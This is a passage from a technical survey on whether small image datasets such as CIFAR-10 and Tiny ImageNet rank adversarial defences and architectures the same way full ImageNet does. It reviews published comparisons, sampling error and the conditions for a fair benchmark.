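Four of the five methods move by one place, so Spearman's coefficient is $1-24/120=0.8$. Neither coefficient shows whether the top-ranked method stays the same. Here it changes, although someone who chose A would lose only one percentage point on ImageNet.

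### Thousands of architectures on tiny pictures

No published study seems to have measured how closely an intermediate dataset's ranking of defences matches full ImageNet's. The nearest is a comparison of network architectures, *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024). (NAS is neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs.) Wu, Liu and colleagues trained all 6,466 distinct designs in a standard collection with seven-step PGD at 8/255, on three datasets and with three seeds each, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

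Wu, Liu and colleagues plot robustness rankings from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 (120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels) against each other. They report a high correlation but give no coefficient. They suggest searching for robust architectures on a small dataset and using them on a larger one.

That is encouraging but weak support for the premise. ImageNet-16-120 pictures have a quarter as many pixels as CIFAR pictures, so the study provides no evidence about large photographs. The designs also vary widely, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack ranging from about 40% to 70%. Almost any dataset would separate the best of these networks from the worst, but researchers usually compare defences that are within a few points of each other.

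The training method can change a ranking far more than these datasets did. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, had already attacked the same 6,466 designs after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the Spearman coefficient between the two studies' rankings under PGD at 8/255 is only 0.38. This is probably partly because such a strong attack leaves most undefended networks near zero accuracy, where small differences mean little. Still, a ranking of undefended networks poorly predicts which design will be most robust after adversarial training.

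### Nine defences on three datasets

Published scores can also be used to check whether datasets rank defences in the same order, though only up to Tiny ImageNet. Gonçalves and colleagues tested nine methods (the unmodified network and eight add-on defences) on three datasets, with two networks and three kinds of adversarial training: standard, TRADES, and MART, which treats misclassified images differently. For each two datasets, the table shows how many of the 36 pairs of methods have the same order on both datasets under AutoAttack, with Kendall's $\tau$ in brackets.

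| Network and training | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 33 (0.83) | 30 (0.67) | 33 (0.83) |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 32 (0.78) | 27 (0.50) | 31 (0.72) |
| ResNet-18, MART | 31 (0.72) | 26 (0.44) | 31 (0.72) |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 26 (0.44) | 30 (0.67) | 26 (0.44) |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 32 (0.78) | 26 (0.44) | 26 (0.44) |
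| WideResNet-34-10, MART | 28 (0.56) | 32 (0.78) | 28 (0.56) |

Overall, the datasets agree on 81% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The last row may be unreliable, because the published MART scores for one defence, RiFT, are identical to its TRADES scores on CIFAR-10 and to its standard-training scores on CIFAR-100. This looks like a copying mistake.

The 81% agreement is slightly higher than the agreement between two networks on the same dataset, where ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 agree on 77% of pairs. Moving from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet therefore changes the ranking no more than switching to a bigger network does, so researchers concerned about their choice of dataset should also consider their choice of architecture.

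Many of the ranking disagreements involve methods with nearly equal scores. With ResNet-18 and standard training, six pairs of methods rank in opposite orders on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and in four of those pairs the CIFAR-10 scores are less than 0.4 points apart. Other disagreements seem real. FTA2C, a defence that tries to repair features damaged by the attack, beats the unmodified ResNet-18 by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 1.1 on Tiny ImageNet. With the wide network, the FPCM defence scores 0.8 points below the unmodified network on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 above it on Tiny ImageNet.

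The top and bottom of the rankings are more stable than the middle. The defence A3 comes first in 16 of the 18 rankings, and two older defences, CAS and CIFS, are nearly always at or near the bottom. But A3 is Gonçalves and colleagues' own method, with settings chosen on CIFAR-10, so its wins are less informative than the order of the other methods. With A3 excluded, the best method on CIFAR-10 is also the best on Tiny ImageNet in only one of the six combinations of network and training, while the best method on CIFAR-100 is also the best on Tiny ImageNet in three.

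The method that ranks first on CIFAR-10 is never more than 1.2 points behind the best available method on Tiny ImageNet, and it always beats the unmodified network. CIFAR-10 would therefore have been good enough for choosing a decent defence, but not for determining which of several good defences was best.

### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

An intermediate dataset also makes it practical to test many more combinations of training and attack, some of which change the ranking more than the dataset does. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on ImageNet-100 against eight kinds of attack and tested each model against all eight. By the earlier rough estimate for ImageNet-100, 48 runs of 90 epochs would take about 7,700 GPU hours on older cards, and ten times as long on full ImageNet.

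Three of the attacks change the pixels within a limit on the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norm of the change, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters its compressed form. Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the image with artificial fog, snowflakes or striped noise, arranged to mislead the network as much as possible.

The budgets of such different attacks have no common unit. To make them comparable, Kang and colleagues used the accuracy that adversarial training can achieve against each attack. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$. It is the best accuracy against attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$ among models of one fixed architecture trained against that same attack, possibly at another size. They then chose six sizes for each attack:

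1. The smallest size is the largest at which an adversarially trained model still scores within 3 points of the 87% clean accuracy of an ordinary one.
2. The largest is the first size that pushes accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
3. Between these limits they doubled the size repeatedly and measured the ATA each time. From the results they picked the six sizes whose ATA values best match those of the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in units of 1/255.

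The last step keeps an attack from looking strong only because it was tested mostly at large sizes. The sizes selected for Gabor noise were 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600.

The score of a model $M$ against one attack, called UAR (unforeseen adversarial robustness), compares its accuracy at the six sizes with the ATA values:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

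A score of 100 means that the model does as well overall as models trained specifically against the attack. For $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet-100, the six ATA values add up to 362.8. A UAR of 72.1 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of about 44% over the six sizes. The mean score, mUAR, averages the six attacks other than $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, which stand in for attacks that the defender did not foresee:

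$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A),\qquad A\in\{\ell_1,\ \text{Elastic},\ \text{JPEG},\ \text{Fog},\ \text{Snow},\ \text{Gabor}\}$$

Training against larger $\ell_\infty$ changes had opposite effects on the two scores beyond a certain point:

| Largest $\ell_\infty$ change in training | UAR against $\ell_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
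| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training perturbation size from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against the attack used in training by 17 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by almost five points. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two scores is only 0.2, even though both were measured for the same six networks on the same images. Training against $\ell_2$ perturbations worked better against unforeseen attacks, with an mUAR of up to 50.7. Training against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

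A team limited to two or three runs, all tested with the attack used in training, would have concluded that stronger training was simply better. The finding is also fairly reliable, because the results barely changed when Kang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other seeds.

A similar experiment used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-56. At equal $\ell_\infty$ budgets, ATA is 4 to 10 points higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100 but falls in much the same way. It drops from 91.0% at 1/255 to 71.3% at 8/255 and 23.1% at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and from 84.6% to 66.9% and 12.9% on ImageNet-100. Judged by this attack alone, CIFAR-10 looks like a reasonable substitute for ImageNet-100.

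Elastic behaves quite differently, with an ATA at size 2 of 78.1% on ImageNet-100 but 45.4% on CIFAR-10. The size limits how many pixels a point in the image may move, and two pixels are a much larger share of a 32-pixel image than of a 224-pixel one. Kang and colleagues also had trouble training against large $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes on CIFAR-10 and suspected that the small images were the cause. Their table of calibrated sizes for CIFAR-10 omits Fog, Snow and Gabor, so there is no six-attack mUAR to compare, and it remains unclear whether the trade-off in the table above has the same shape on CIFAR-10.

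### Convolutional networks against transformers

The clearest known case of rankings reversing between datasets involves architectures. For years, wide convolutional networks led RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while transformers led on ImageNet, so a researcher who chose an architecture by its CIFAR-10 score would have chosen the wrong one for ImageNet.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported that a transformer reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.07% for the best convolutional network they tested. On CIFAR-100, the transformer led by 44.07% to 42.67%. So CIFAR-sized images do not in themselves favour convolutional networks.

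Data volume explains much of the original reversal. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training from none to all. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, had 56.9% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD with no synthetic images and 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. The best WideResNet-70-16 without extra data scores 57.61% on RobustBench under the stronger AutoAttack, so the transformer would probably have ranked below it if both had trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

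The optimiser, the rule for updating a network's weights, also mattered. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for convolutional networks, the transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy and has no robust score. With Lion, a newer optimiser, it reached 94% clean and 71% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 gained only 0.1 points of robust accuracy from the same switch. When researchers trained transformers with the convolutional recipe, their results therefore reflected the recipe as much as the architecture.

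The size of the final lead is another matter:

| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier convolutional network | 2,000 | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2, loss settings usual for wide convolutional networks | 2,000 | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2, adjusted loss settings | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2, a larger transformer | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

With equal training, the smaller transformer and the convolutional network perform almost equally well, although the transformer has only about a third of the parameters. Training five times as long accounts for 2.8 points of the 3.9-point lead. The study did not train a large convolutional network for the same 10,000 epochs. Bartoldson's convolutional network reached 73.71%, so more computation helps convolutional networks too.

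A transformer can also overtake a convolutional network on the same test images. This happened when Wang, Li and colleagues added web images to the training data and enlarged both networks. The apparent difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was therefore at least partly a difference in the amount of training data. Cutting ImageNet to a tenth of its images could easily make architectures that need a lot of data rank too low, even if the photographs stay full-size.

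Changing the perturbation budget can also change how architectures rank. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* trains four architectures on ImageNet-100. ResNet-50 has the lowest robust accuracy at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a budget of 3, it is about one percentage point ahead of the third-place network and second only to DenseNet-161, which ranks first at all four budgets.

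### Findings and gains on larger datasets

Explanations of why networks fail seem to carry over to other datasets better than close rankings of methods do. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) investigated which part of a network makes it vulnerable. They divided a normally trained network into six blocks and used adversarial examples to retrain only the blocks before or after a chosen point, with the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made the network much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not.

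They found the same pattern on Imagenette and ImageNet, except that later blocks mattered somewhat more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and middle blocks were also important on ImageNet. The shift on Imagenette, the intermediate dataset, was thus in the same direction as on ImageNet. Some of the shift may come from differences in training, however. The ImageNet network had one-step adversarial training at 4/255 without clean images, while the others had seven-step PGD training at 8/255 with half of each batch clean.

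A much larger comparison also found an effect that had the same direction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but differed in size. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies attackers who cannot see the target network and prepare their images on a substitute. Across 181 existing networks and nine attacks, attackers did better when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, a matching substitute lowered accuracy by 49 points more than a mismatched one on CIFAR-10 and 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, the differences were 4.6 and 1.7 points.

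New training methods also often gain less on larger datasets. The table shows these gains in percentage points. The rows for Gonçalves and colleagues and for *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues) give the gain over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The remaining row, from *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021), gives the average gain over the best earlier methods against attacks not used in training.

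| Method and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, WideResNet | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues, ResNets | 1.7 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.9 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues, wide ResNets | 6.8 | 1.2 | – | – | 1.5 |
| Azizmalayeri and Rohban, ResNets | 5.9 | – | – | 3.2 | – |

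Every gain is smaller on the largest dataset tested than on CIFAR-10, but none disappears. Percentage points exaggerate some of the shrinkage because baseline scores are lower on harder datasets. The 1.8-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is 11% of the baseline's robust accuracy, compared with 7% for the 3.0-point gain on CIFAR-10.

With the wide networks in *Generalist++*, the gain on CIFAR-100 predicts the gain on ImageNet far better than the gain on CIFAR-10 does. The version of the method with three specialised networks scores 1.1 points below standard training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 points above it with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet runs also used half the budget, fewer attack steps and twice as many epochs.

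Papers also tend to compare fewer methods on larger datasets, so a method can look dominant there because its strongest rivals are missing. Azizmalayeri and Rohban dropped most of their baselines on ImageNet-100 because they lacked computing power, much as *Generalist++* did on ImageNet. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025), which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, compares only three earlier algorithms on Tiny ImageNet because the experiments take longer. It also cuts the test budget from 4/255 to 2/255.

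*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its distillation method improves robust accuracy by 2.8% on average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and several ImageNet subsets. An average can hide differences between datasets, so the separate gains would be more useful for predicting performance at full scale.

### Sampling error and typical gains

Even if the true ranking of all methods were the same on two datasets, the measured rankings would differ by chance. The table applies the earlier formulas, with the same assumptions, to common test set sizes.

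| Test images | Where researchers use this number | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Small samples, some validation sets | 1.6 points | ±2.0 points |
| 3,925 | Imagenette | 0.8 points | ±1.0 points |
| 5,000 | ImageNet-100, RobustBench's ImageNet sample | 0.7 points | ±0.9 points |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 points | ±0.6 points |

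A three-point gain on CIFAR-10 is well outside the margin. The 0.9-point gain of *Generalist++* with a ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 ImageNet images, is at the edge of the margin, and the transformer's 0.24-point lead after 2,000 epochs is well inside it. In one of the rankings by Gonçalves and colleagues, four defences on CIFAR-100 score between 26.20% and 26.24%, a difference of four test images, so their order is uninformative.

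Suppose one defence is truly better than another by half a point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. A test with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would rank them correctly about 94% of the time, and one with 5,000 ImageNet-100 images about 87% of the time. The two tests would give opposite rankings in roughly 17% of such cases. So when methods are closely matched, a fair amount of the apparent disagreement between datasets is noise.

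Results also vary between training runs. Wang, Mo and colleagues omit standard deviations because they are below 0.5 points, which they call negligible, but they are not negligible compared with a gain of 0.1 points on CIFAR-100.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether a dataset ranks methods correctly, researchers have to change the dataset and as little else as possible. Most published comparisons also change the budget, the network, the training length or the list of rivals. A fair comparison needs the following:

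- **The same methods on every dataset.** Rank agreement is undefined for a rival that appears on only one of them.
- **The same network and the same training data**, including synthetic images. If small pictures require a different first layer, every method should get it.
- **The same computation.** An epoch is a poor unit when one method needs ten attack steps and another needs one.
- **The same threat model and attack**, run on the same test images. If the customary budgets differ between datasets, one extra test at a common budget would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the attacker.
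- **Similar clean accuracy**, or a plot of both accuracies.
- **Several training seeds**, and separate validation images for choosing settings and deciding when to stop.

Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and the choice of setting can decide the ranking. In the *Generalist++* comparison, SCORE ranks last of twelve earlier methods for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but third on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is one of the highest of the twelve on CIFAR-10 (87.7%) and the lowest on CIFAR-100 (44.3%), so it probably moved from one end of the trade-off to the other. Azizmalayeri and Rohban avoid this problem by adjusting each method's training attack until all the networks have similar clean accuracy.

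*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) follows many of these rules for fast adversarial training. It trains every method for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and three seeds. For each run, it keeps the checkpoint that does best under ten-step PGD on a validation set of 1,000 images, or 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. It also gives every method the same weight averaging and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, and argues that this favours none of them.

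That argument doesn't always hold, because equal settings can suit one method better than another. Wu, Song and colleagues found that their transformer tolerated a label smoothing of 0.4, the value this benchmark uses, while earlier work had found that such high values hurt wide convolutional networks. Equal tuning effort is fairer than equal settings, but it takes more runs, and this is where a dataset that needs little compute helps most.

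Tiny ImageNet is the largest dataset in *FastAT Benchmark* and in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which proposes one defence for many attack strengths. *PRBench* (2025), a standardised comparison of training methods, also includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Researchers could already use such results to calculate rank agreement among the small datasets, but they lack results for the same set of methods on full ImageNet.

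By the earlier estimates, training ten methods with three seeds on both ImageNet-100 and ImageNet would take about 8,800 GPU hours, less than a tenth of what Wu, Liu and colleagues used to rank architectures. The estimates assume fifteen epochs per run, which might be too few, and tuning would add to the total, but a large laboratory could run the experiment.
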